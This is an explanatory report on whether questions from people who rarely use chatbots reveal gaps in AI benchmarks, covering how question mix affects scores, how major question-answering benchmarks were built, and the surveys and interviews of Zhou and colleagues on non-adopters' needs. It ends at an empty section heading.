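# Do questions from people who rarely use chatbots reveal weaknesses that current AI benchmarks miss?

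## What a benchmark score measures, and who does not use chatbots

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Testers give each model the same questions, mark the answers and publish the percentage correct. These scores are the usual evidence that one chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers typed questions in conversation) is better than another.

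Benchmark builders take many of their questions from exams, quizzes, search queries and the stored conversations of people who already use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should also start from the needs of non-adopters, people who never use chatbots or use them only once every couple of months. Such a person may want to know what a new term means, or what an insurance policy covers. One objection is that existing tests may already measure the ability these questions require, so new questions would only confirm old scores. Another is that the problem may arise in the conversation, when people leave out details and misread answers, and a better list of questions would miss that too. Weighing these positions requires knowing what a score averages.

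### A score depends on the mix of questions

Suppose a benchmark contains several types of question. Its overall score is

S = Σ (share of type × accuracy on type)

where the sum runs over all the types and the shares add up to 1. The accuracies describe the model. The shares describe a choice that somebody made when assembling the benchmark.

The simplest way to classify questions is as factoid or analytical. A factoid question has a short answer that a single source can verify, while an analytical question calls for explanation, comparison, judgement or advice. For borderline cases, *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of language models for information-seeking, tells annotators to count how-to requests, predictions and requests for personal advice as analytical. "What is the state pension age?" is therefore factoid and "Should I retire at 63?" is analytical. Three annotators trained on the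 guidelines labelled the same 990 queries, and their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Labelling alone therefore introduces some error into any estimate of how many analytical questions people ask.

An invented example shows how much a benchmark's mix of questions can affect the score. One model answers three types of question with the accuracies below, and two benchmark builders include those types in different proportions.

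| Type of question | Accuracy | Share in mix A | Share in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Explanations | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Personal circumstances | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall score** | | **88.5%** | **81%** |

The same model scores 47.5 + 27 + 14 = 88.5% on mix A and 19 + 27 + 35 = 81% on mix B. The whole 7.5-point drop comes from moving 30% of the questions from a type the model answers with 95% accuracy to a type it answers with 70% accuracy (0.3 × 25 = 7.5). Rankings can also change. A rival model that gets 85% right on every type scores lower than this one on mix A but higher on mix B.

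*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes a related point using a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre spans, which are safe, and eight-metre spans, which sag. The average span is five metres long, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Similarly, the paper models an AI system that knows the answers at scattered points and guesses in between, and users often land in the wide gaps because those take up more room. This theoretical result assumes that people's tasks fall evenly across the whole space, whereas real users may cluster where the system is strong. Even so, a benchmark average can differ from what users experience whenever the benchmark weights tasks differently from the way those users do.

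*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues, found that 55.2% of benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Another 12.3% relied only on datasets that were easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Targeted sampling is better than relying on easily available datasets, but the mix of items still reflects the builders' idea of the subject, which may not match what any particular group of people asks.

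### When a type of question is missing

Readers can recalculate a benchmark score for a different mix of questions if its publishers report accuracy for each type of question, not just an overall score. They multiply each accuracy by that type's share of the questions a group asks, then add the results. The drop from 88.5% to 81% was calculated this way, without a new test.

Nor does the method work for a type of question that the benchmark never contains. Suppose the builders had used only short facts and explanations, in a 60/40 mix. The model would score 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 90 = 93%. Now consider people who ask in the proportions of mix B, with half their questions about personal circumstances. Their score is

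0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × a = 46 + 0.5a

where a is the model's accuracy on personal questions. Nothing in the benchmark's results fixes a. If it is 70, these people get 81%. If it is 94, they get 93%, the same as the published score. On the data alone it could be anything from 0 to 100, so their true figure lies somewhere between 46% and 96%. The width of that range, 50 points, is simply the share of the missing type, and ten thousand more questions about short facts would not narrow it. To narrow it, someone must either test the missing type or assume that performance carries over from the types already tested.

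The assumption is often reasonable, since a model that explains tax law well probably has some of what it needs to advise a taxpayer. The first reply to Zhou and colleagues depends on it. The reason to doubt it is that language models can be excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that looks much the same, which is what "jagged" refers to in the title of Gans's paper.

Testing researchers treat this problem as a question of content validity, or whether a test's tasks cover the domain it is supposed to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes content validity from reliability. A benchmark can produce the same score on every run and still leave out much of its subject.

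A *coverage gap* is a kind of question that people have but benchmarks leave out. A *capability gap* is a kind of question on which a model does worse than expected from its existing benchmark scores. In the example with two types, personal questions are a coverage gap whatever the value of a. If a is 94, there is no capability gap, because the result is about what a reader would expect from a score of 93%. If a is 70, there is a capability gap of roughly 23 points. The fall from 88.5% to 81% in the earlier example involves neither gap, because mix A already included personal questions and its publishers could have found the 70% score in their own results.

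Evidence that people who rarely use chatbots ask about different things, even very different ones, shows at most a coverage gap. To find out whether their questions reveal capability gaps that benchmarks miss, someone has to put the questions to models and mark the answers.

### Who does not use chatbots

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said that they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The share varies most by age: 34% among adults under 30, 39% among those aged 30 to 49, 58% among those aged 50 to 64, and 77% among those aged 65 and over. About half of White, Black and Hispanic adults never use chatbots, compared with 29% of English-speaking Asian adults. Counting people who try a chatbot once every few months would make the group of non-adopters larger.

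Britain has somewhat fewer. DSIT (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. In the previous three months, 56% had used AI that produces text in reply to a query, and 59% had used some form of generative AI, which also includes image tools and workplace agents. The British figures fall with age even more steeply than the American ones, to 18% of people aged 75 to 84 and 8% of those aged 85 or over. Three quarters of people with a degree had used generative AI, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), based on 7,533 British adults in autumn 2025, puts use of AI tools at 54%, roughly in line with DSIT's figures.

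Pew also gave its non-users five possible reasons and asked how much each one counted.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

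The percentages for the major reasons add up to 191%, so the average non-user has nearly two of them. Addressing one would often leave another. In the Pew survey, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely.

### Refusing a technology and being shut out of it

Scholars had this argument about the internet 25 years ago. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach*, Wyatt (2000) objected to treating everyone offline as a person who lacked access and would gladly accept it. She sorted non-users by whether they had ever used the internet and whether they stayed away by choice. Her later chapter *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003) is the usual reference for the resulting four groups: resisters never wanted the internet, rejecters tried it and gave it up, the excluded could not get access, and the expelled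 had access and lost it. Cost, skill and location matter for people who are shut out, whereas people who stay away by choice might respond to a new service, or might not respond to anything. Wyatt used herself as an example. She had a driving licence and could afford a car but did not want one, and a survey of car ownership could easily have recorded her as deprived.

Former users deserve more attention than chatbot surveys give them. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024 and stopped using it because of a wrong answer could truthfully choose Pew's category for people who "do not ever use" chatbots.

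In *Beyond The User* (2009), Satchell and Dourish widened the list to six forms of non-use: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement and disinterest. They complained that designers of computer systems notice only the laggards and regard them as future customers. Surveys handle displacement worst. In a village with one telephone, a neighbour may relay messages for everybody, and the people who never touch the handset still depend on it. A man whose daughter puts his pension question to a chatbot is in the same position. Pew would count him as a non-user, though his question has reached a model in his daughter's words.

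The reasons Pew reports do not match these groups exactly, but better evaluation could matter more to people who give some of these reasons than to people who give others.

Distrust of accuracy is the reason for non-use most directly connected to benchmarks, because a test can provide evidence about whether the distrust is justified. It is a major reason for 45% of non-users, or about 23% of all US adults. If models did badly on the questions these people have, their distrust would be well founded and developers would know what to fix. Good results on those questions would give them relevant evidence, which high scores on exam questions do not, but they would still have to hear about the results and believe them.

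Accuracy tests don't measure privacy, since the company holds the same record of a person's medical bill whether or not the chatbot answers correctly. Questions about personal circumstances also require personal details, and a cautious person who withholds an income or a diagnosis may get a vaguer answer than a benchmark with complete questions would suggest. This caution extends to people who do use AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit how much they use it, largely over privacy and security. How important privacy appears to be to non-users depends on how the survey question is worded. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which covers the European Union in 2025 and records people's main reason, only 7% of non-users named privacy and security, while 64% said they felt no need for the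 tools.

Lack of interest is the most common reason and also the hardest to interpret. In *Taking no seriously*, Kaye (2026) asked roughly 100 US adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week to explain why in their own words. The sample is small and Kaye's employer, Inflection AI, sells chatbots, but respondents answered before seeing any list of reasons that might have influenced them. The most common answer, by a wide margin, was that they had no use for a chatbot. One respondent said that "traditional Google searches fill my information-seeking needs". That person has questions but is content to answer them with a search engine. Better evaluation could matter to them only if it compared a chatbot with the search engine on their own questions and the chatbot did better, and it could not matter to someone with no unmet need. Satchell and Dourish suggest that people may also lose interest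 because researchers have been working on problems that few people outside the field have. If so, "not interested" is partly a symptom of a coverage gap, although ticking that box on a survey cannot establish this.

People who do not know how to use a chatbot come closest to being excluded. In the British survey, 32% of non-users felt they did not know enough about AI to use it. The true figure is probably higher, because DSIT asked the question only online, and the paper forms went mainly to older and poorer households. The hard part for beginners is wording a question and typing it in, which the testers have already done in an ordinary benchmark. A test in which beginners typed in problems of their own would include this step.

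## Whose questions current benchmarks contain

Researchers have tested question answering in language models with a few well-known question sets, including SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, MMLU and SimpleQA. All but SimpleQA appeared between 2016 and 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. How the builders filtered the questions matters as much as where they found them, because they discarded almost all questions of some kinds.

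### Questions by people who knew the answer

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to test reading comprehension. They picked 536 articles at random from the 10,000 highest-ranked on English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. Crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) in the United States and Canada spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions about it and highlighting the answers. Each answer had to appear word for word in the paragraph. This produced 107,785 questions, such as "What causes precipitation to fall?", to which the answer is "gravity".

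Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from questions on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites because they wanted questions that nobody had written for a computer. They removed questions of fewer than four words as too simple or too vague. They also searched the web and Wikipedia for documents on each question and set aside questions whose answers appeared in none of them, which cut the collection from 110,495 to about 96,000. In a sample of 200, nearly 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.

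MMLU consists largely of exam questions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students gather 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. They chose multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to grade. They also wanted specialised subjects that people must study, since models were already doing well on common-sense tests. Some questions call for judgement, such as one asking whether a salesman injured by an explosive charge in a hermit's driveway can recover damages. But that question supplies the facts and possible answers, whereas someone with their own legal problem usually has to work out which facts matter.

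### Questions from search engines

People who type a question into a search engine usually want to know the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 300,000 such questions from Google's query stream. Each query went through five steps.

1. It had to be at least eight words long, and several people had to have typed it within a short period.
2. It had to match one of five grammatical patterns. Some patterns begin with "who", "when" or "where" and a suitable verb. Others need several named things in the query, or a phrase that names a category, as in "american comedian on have i got news for you".
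3. The team ran the query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.
4. An annotator who had not yet seen the page marked the question as good or bad. Bad questions were ambiguous, incomprehensible, reliant on a false assumption, in search of an opinion, or not clearly a request for facts.
5. For a good question, the annotator looked for a passage on the Wikipedia page that contained the whole answer, and then for a short answer inside that passage.

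The first three steps remove queries, and the last two only label them. Annotators found a full passage for 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. The 51% without a passage stayed in the dataset, and systems are expected to indicate that the page has no answer to them. A system therefore gets no credit for giving good advice to someone who asked for an opinion.

The patterns in step 2 let through most kinds of question except those that begin with "how to", as Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge. Step 1 probably removes many personal questions, because few people type the same query if it includes their own age, income or town. An invented query such as "can i claim my late husband's state pension" might pass step 1, since it has eight words and several widows might well type it in the same week. It would still need a Wikipedia page near the top of the results, where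 a government site is more likely to be. If it had one, the annotator might find the general rules on the page, but could not tell whether this widow qualifies.

Microsoft used looser filters for *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). It sampled queries from the logs of its search engine, Bing, and used a classifier to discard those that were not questions, such as searches for a particular website. The dataset grew to 1,010,916 questions. For each one, human editors read about ten passages from the web and either wrote an answer or marked the question as unanswerable.

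The resulting benchmark contains more than factoid questions. By the team's automatic classification, 53% of the questions call for a description, 26% for a number, and the rest for a person, place or other named thing. Some personal questions also remain, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", which refers to a student aid programme in Ontario. A relevant passage explains that applicants must be citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. An editor can repeat those conditions but does not know which the person meets. Other queries, such as one about the type of circulation in which oxygenated blood flows, read like homework, so search logs also contain examiners' questions.

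### One indisputable answer that never changes

SimpleQA is the only one of the six from the chatbot era. OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write its 4,326 short factual questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer so that marking would be easy. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are correct. A trainer had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to specify the season. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the original answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

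Those rules exclude many factual questions that people have good reason to ask. They rule out "What is the state pension age?" because governments change it. They also rule out asking what a new term means, because a correct explanation can take many forms and the meaning may still be changing.

The team also selected for difficulty. While writing a question, the trainer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives a slightly different rule, that most questions had to induce a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Under either rule, the trainers discarded questions that the models handled well. GPT-4o's score of 38% therefore does not estimate how often it gets ordinary facts right. The score is also a poor baseline for measuring a capability gap, since a model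 could do much better on non-adopters' factual questions than on SimpleQA.

The selection of questions alone can change a model's score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to create *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed duplicates, ambiguous items and wrong answers, and balanced the topics. They also dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict AI companies' use of their content. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that three leading models had all missed. Finally, they discarded 73 questions that the leading models all got right, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6.

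Haas and colleagues also found 119 questions in the original set, 2.7% of the benchmark, about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) puts the number at 117 and attributes them to one contributor. A single contributor is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI released no identifiers for the question writers.

The finding about Colombian questions came from a wider audit, in which Zahra and colleagues examined all 4,326 items for cultural narrowness. They scored each question from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including whether it requires exactly one answer, whether checking it depends on English sources, and whether someone could answer it from oral or community knowledge. The average total was 1.78, where the worst possible was 12. Every question received 1 point for relying on English sources, and 54.8% received no other points.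 Only 362 questions (8.4%) concerned the Global South, and 128 of those were about Colombia. Leaving Colombia out reduces the share to 5.4%.

The counts of questions by country are more dependable than the cultural scores. Software did the first round of scoring, and when two people independently scored 52 of the questions, their agreement varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.94 for whether a question requires one answer but −0.40, worse than chance, for whether it leaves out the Global South or shows it through a colonial lens. The audit also did not test whether chatbot users would find the questions more relevant than non-users would.

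### Which of these sets developers still report

Most of these benchmarks are no longer widely used. Kwiatkowski and colleagues noted in 2019 that systems already outperformed humans on SQuAD, and by 2024 Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) lists the benchmarks that seven AI developers had reported for their recent models. The list includes MMLU and SimpleQA but not SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions or MS MARCO.

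In 2026 even those two have lost prominence. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July, it highlighted two programming tests, one cybersecurity test and one biology test. None of the six older sets was among them. Launch announcements include only selected results, so MMLU or SimpleQA may survive in longer technical documents. Still, the prominent tests now consist largely of specialist work, so the complaint that developers judge new models by trivia is out of date. Specialist work is at least as different from a question about a pension as trivia is.

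### Questions from people who do use chatbots

Some evaluations take their questions from people who already use chatbots. WildBench draws its tasks from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Arena-Hard draws difficult prompts from the website Chatbot Arena. Both favour demanding requests, so they underrepresent the simpler questions these users ask.

Frequent users write most of the questions in chatbot logs. Suppose that among 100 adults, 50 never use a chatbot, 20 ask it one question every three months, and 30 ask ten questions a week. Over 13 weeks, the 30 frequent users type 3,900 questions and the other 70 adults type 20, or about 0.5% of the total. A benchmark builder who samples 1,000 of these questions at random can expect about five from the occasional users and none from the people who never use chatbots.

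Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also relies on its visitors to judge the answers. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the standard chess formula, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. In May 2025 the best Google model had 1,420 points on the site's web development ranking and the best Anthropic model had 1,357. A lead of 63 points works out at about 59% of the votes. That percentage describes the prompts these visitors chose to type and the answers they happened to prefer. Someone who stays away contributes neither.

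Little is known about who visits Arena. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chats from the platform, and found that 76.3% were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users worldwide. They conclude that Arena reflects the preferences of English-speaking, technically minded early adopters. The sample supports the point about language, but it contains conversations rather than votes, and a writer's technical background cannot be inferred from the language of a prompt.

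### Do factoid benchmarks reflect frequent users?

The history of the six factoid benchmarks suggests that they were not modelled on frequent chatbot users, as people sometimes claim. Five are older than ChatGPT, and the writers of the sixth followed a specification that OpenAI had designed to make answers easy to mark. Zhou and colleagues' criticism of factoid benchmarks may still be sound, but the reason cannot be that adopters wrote the questions.

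The search-based sets may even represent non-adopters' questions better than chat logs do. In the 2010s almost everybody with an internet connection used a search engine, including many people who avoid chatbots today. The respondent in Kaye's survey who was satisfied with Google could have typed one of the queries in Natural Questions. The sets still leave out people who were offline at the time and the questions that the filters removed.

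People who already use chatbots have their own reasons to complain about current benchmarks. Miller and Tang used a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers to identify job tasks that ChatGPT could speed up considerably, and sorted these tasks into six uses of AI. They checked the six uses against Anthropic's data on more than four million prompts to Claude, in which the 100 most common work tasks made up just over half of all use. They then looked for a benchmark that matched each use.

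| Use | Share of use within the 100 tasks | Best match among benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. The most serious omission is reviewing work, such as checking an email for tone, which is relevant to more than half of the tasks but has no widely adopted benchmark. Structuring data has none either, but this matters less because it is relevant to only 4% of tasks. SimpleQA is only a loose match for retrieving information. Its rule that answers must be stable would exclude Miller and Tang's own example of that use, a question about the current price of mangoes in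 Australia.

Two researchers sorted the tasks by hand. Both of their sources concern work, so the study provides little evidence about what adopters ask at home. Logs can also misrepresent adopters themselves. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, yet nearly two thirds of the common prompts in the Claude data involve technical help. They suggest that programmers send many prompts in a row and other people send fewer. Claude's popularity with programmers could also explain some of the difference.

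*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) gives more precise figures for a single subject. It compares 6,070 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate science. About half of the chatbot questions came from the general logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest from ClimateQ&A, a specialised service used by the French public. A language model labelled every question by topic, by what the person wanted, and by the form of answer they would expect. A question could have up to three labels in each category, and better-fitting labels received more weight. If there were two, the better fit counted for two thirds and the other for one third.

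Requests to look up a fact made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than their share of the real questions. People more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they expected paragraphs or lists where the benchmark called for a short value or a choice between options. The topics differed even more. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, which had almost nothing on climate policy or the move to clean energy. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the choice of topic does not explain them. *WildSEEK* offers similar evidence outside climate, finding that most real information-seeking queries are analytical.

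The climate study's title refers to benchmarks in general, but the study tests only ClimaQA. A language model generated ClimaQA's graduate-level questions from textbooks, so it is unsurprising that they differ from the public's questions. Liu and colleagues found a coverage gap but did not score any model's answers, so it is still unknown whether models do worse on the missing questions.

### Three sets of questions to compare

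If benchmarks already match adopters' questions poorly, showing that they also match non-adopters' questions poorly does not establish that non-adopters need anything different. Establishing that requires comparing benchmark questions, adopters' questions and non-adopters' questions with one another.

The climate figures can illustrate this. Fact look-up made up about 60% of the benchmark and about 20% of the questions from chatbot users. Let n be its percentage among non-adopters' questions, which Liu and colleagues did not measure. The distance between the benchmark and non-adopters is then

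60 − n = (60 − 20) + (20 − n)

The first bracket is the benchmark's mismatch with adopters, which builders could correct by sampling from chat logs. Only the second is specific to non-adopters. If n is 20, the second bracket is zero, and chat logs would represent both groups on this measure. If n is 10, the benchmark is 50 points from non-adopters, and sampling from chat logs would remove 40 of those points. If n is 45, the benchmark is only 15 points from non-adopters, and replacing its questions with adopters' would widen the distance to 25.

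Liu and colleagues made one comparison with questions that people asked each other rather than a chatbot, using 1,023 questions from four climate forums on Reddit. Each chatbot source scored at least 0.85 against the forums for similarity in its mix of topics, where 1 means identical. The purposes of the questions differed more. About 37% of the Reddit questions asked for reasoning or causes, while the general chat logs contained more requests to write something, which few people would post on a forum. If non-adopters resemble people who ask other people, chat logs might cover their topics reasonably well but contain too many writing tasks. However, Reddit users are not a sample of non-adopters, and many of them probably use chatbots.

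## The case for starting from non-adopters' needs

Research on people who already use chatbots cannot show what everybody else would ask. Zhou and colleagues therefore interviewed and surveyed non-adopters, and they use the results to argue that developers should consult such people when building and testing chatbots. This is a position paper, so the studies mainly illustrate the argument. Zhou and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 and published the paper in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Both versions have the same title, authors and abstract.

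### How missing people could hide a model's failures

Developers learn what people want from a chatbot largely through interaction logs (stored conversations) and preference data (records of which of two answers people liked better). They use the preference data to train models to give the kind of answer people preferred.

Suppose many retired teachers cannot work out their pensions and none of them asks a chatbot for help. Their question never appears in chatbot logs, so benchmark builders who sample from those logs do not test it. A model can then get it wrong without lowering any published score, and developers have no score to improve. Zhou and colleagues accept that models built on adopters' data may also be useful for other people's needs, but argue that nobody can count on this without deliberate testing and correction.

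Logs are an especially poor guide if people stop using a chatbot because it fails them. Suppose a chatbot meets the needs of 100 people 90% of the time and the needs of another 100 people 60% of the time. Everyone asks one question a month and gives up after the first bad answer.

| Month | Questions from the well-served group | Questions from the badly served group | Good answers in that month's log |
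|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 75% |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 78% |
| 3 | 81 | 36 | 81% |
| 4 | 73 | 22 | 83% |

By the fourth month, the badly served group sends only 23% of the questions, so the share of good answers has risen by eight percentage points even though the model has not changed. A developer who looked only at the log would see steady improvement.

Zhou and colleagues speculate that there is a cycle of this kind, in which chatbots neglect non-adopters' needs and fewer of these people take part as a result. This would better explain the absence of people who tried a chatbot and gave up than the absence of people who never tried one.

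Researchers' own interests may make the omission harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who study language models tend to work on what people like themselves need, a habit called "me-search". They point to the many papers on writing code, and to tests of web-browsing programs that involve shopping, dining and travel. Adopters share many of these interests, so researchers would not learn from adopters' logs what both groups have overlooked.

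The paper compares this with car safety. Engineers tested seat belts mainly on male bodies, and women still suffer higher rates of injury and death in crashes. Researchers could count the injured women, but Zhou and colleagues have no equivalent count of chatbots' wrong answers to non-adopters' questions.

### Interviews about everyday difficulties

In 15 pilot sessions with ChatGPT, the researchers found that non-adopters had great difficulty imagining uses for it, so asking them what they would like a chatbot to do did not work well. Showing them common uses, such as writing code or answering trivia, might have given them ideas but would also have suggested that these were the correct uses. The researchers decided to ask about the greatest pain points in people's daily lives instead.

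In spring 2024 the researchers interviewed 23 people by video, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They took their task categories from the *Survey of Adult Skills*, an international study by the OECD, and asked about technology, reading and calculation, learning, organising, physical work and dealing with other people. Two questions were directly about information: which topics people struggled to find high-quality information on, and what they wished someone would explain better. The interviewers demonstrated ChatGPT only after these questions, so the demonstration could not have influenced the answers, but the interviewees knew from the recruitment email that the study was about chatbots.

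Several of them described problems that a short fact would not solve. One could not find anybody who understood pensions and wished for "a consultation, someone who understood where we're at". Another, a Black woman, wanted to know which diseases are common among African Americans and how to reduce her risk. Others had trouble with insurance or immigration. Technology itself was also an obstacle. One person had quit a nursing degree after five years because she was uncomfortable with computers.

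Zhou and colleagues then sorted the needs in the transcripts into themes. They describe getting good information on complex topics as a key pain point, but only five of the 23 interviewees mentioned needing information that search queries alone cannot provide, as their definition requires. By comparison, 11 had trouble using software or keeping up with new technology, and 13 mentioned domestic work or other unpaid work such as organising and planning. The narrow definition may leave out some information needs, including anything a person could have looked up but had not. Still, the interviews more strongly support the claim that non-adopters need help running a household than the claim that they lack information.

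The interviewers' script may also have shaped some of the topics. It lists finance and retirement funds among its examples of subjects that are hard to research, and its example of a tedious task is finding a new health care provider. One interviewee complained about pensions, and another about not having found a dentist in almost two years. People might well have raised these common problems unprompted, but the paper does not record who heard which example.

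The 23 interviewees do not represent non-adopters in general, because Zhou and colleagues began with people in their own communities and asked them for further contacts. Nineteen of the interviewees were women, seven worked in health care, and only one was 60 or older. Fourteen had never used a chatbot, and most of the others had used one no more than ten times in the past year. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the sample is representative. They used the interviews to find needs they might not have thought of, which a small sample can do.

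The sample matters more for their claim that many non-adopters would like to use chatbots. One interviewee's younger sister had promised to teach them to use ChatGPT but never got round to it, and another said they would love to learn more. However, people who agree to discuss chatbots for an hour are probably more curious about them than most. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, only 5% of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year.

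### What 230 people chose as their most important tasks

In spring 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran a survey comparing 136 non-adopters with 94 adopters, all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person chose the three most important tasks in their work or personal life from a list of ten.

| Task | Which group chose it more often |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work | Non-adopters, by a factor of more than four |
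| Caring for others | Non-adopters, by 60% |
| Technology navigation, such as uploading tax documents | Adopters |
| Writing and reading | Adopters |
| Creative tasks | Adopters |
| Obtaining and understanding information | No significant difference |
| Calculation | No significant difference |
| Learning new skills | No significant difference |
| Cooperating, coordinating and negotiating | No significant difference |
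| Communication, such as explaining something | No significant difference |

To decide which differences were significant, the researchers used a two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between the two groups by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that chose the task, p is the share in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If the groups had the same preferences, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

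About half of the non-adopters must have chosen physical tasks, compared with 11% to 13% of adopters, given the z of 6.13 and the ratio of a little over four to one. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a billion surveys. For caregiving, z was 2.35, which corresponds to roughly 40% of non-adopters and 25% of adopters.

The caregiving result is much weaker. Its z of 2.35 gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the groups did not differ. That is convincing enough for a single comparison, but the researchers compared ten tasks. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, a strict and widely used remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to 0.005,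 so the caregiving result is no longer statistically significant.

The finding about physical tasks holds up under any such correction, but it is also the furthest from a question someone might ask a chatbot. A person who ticks "physical labor" may just have a job or household that involves a lot of it. Zhou and colleagues reply that such work includes planning and coordination. One interviewee, for example, wanted help fitting pupils from two school grades into a timetable. Language models could plausibly help with that, but the survey did not ask whether people wanted help with planning physical work or with the work itself.

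Adopters and non-adopters did not differ significantly on the task closest to the question of whether non-adopters need different information, but the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. With groups of this size, if about 40% of people choose a task, the gap has to reach roughly 13 percentage points to count as significant. The survey also measured only how important information was to people, so an adopter and a non-adopter could both put it in their top three while one needs help with a tax form and the other with a research paper.

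The survey result for technology navigation seems to contradict the interviews. Interviewees wanted help with booking sites and online documents, but in the survey, adopters called such tasks important more often than non-adopters did. One possible reason is that people who find websites difficult arrange their lives to need them less. Another is that everyone recruited through Prolific can use a website well enough to earn money on it.

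The format of the question could also account for part of the difference. Because everyone chose exactly three tasks, the percentages for the ten tasks add up to 300 in each group. Non-adopters chose physical tasks and caregiving more often, by a combined total of more than 50 percentage points, so their percentages for the other tasks had to be lower by the same total. They could therefore have chosen technology navigation less often even if they needed just as much help with it.

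The researchers also asked about difficulty. Each person chose the three tasks they found most painful, and the groups mostly agreed. The only difference Zhou and colleagues mention is that adopters found learning new skills more painful. These results weaken their case, because difficulty is a better sign of an unmet need than importance is. The survey also asked how much more help people needed with each task and whether they would use a good AI tool for it. Those answers would have been more informative still, but the paper does not report them.

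### Who counted as a non-adopter

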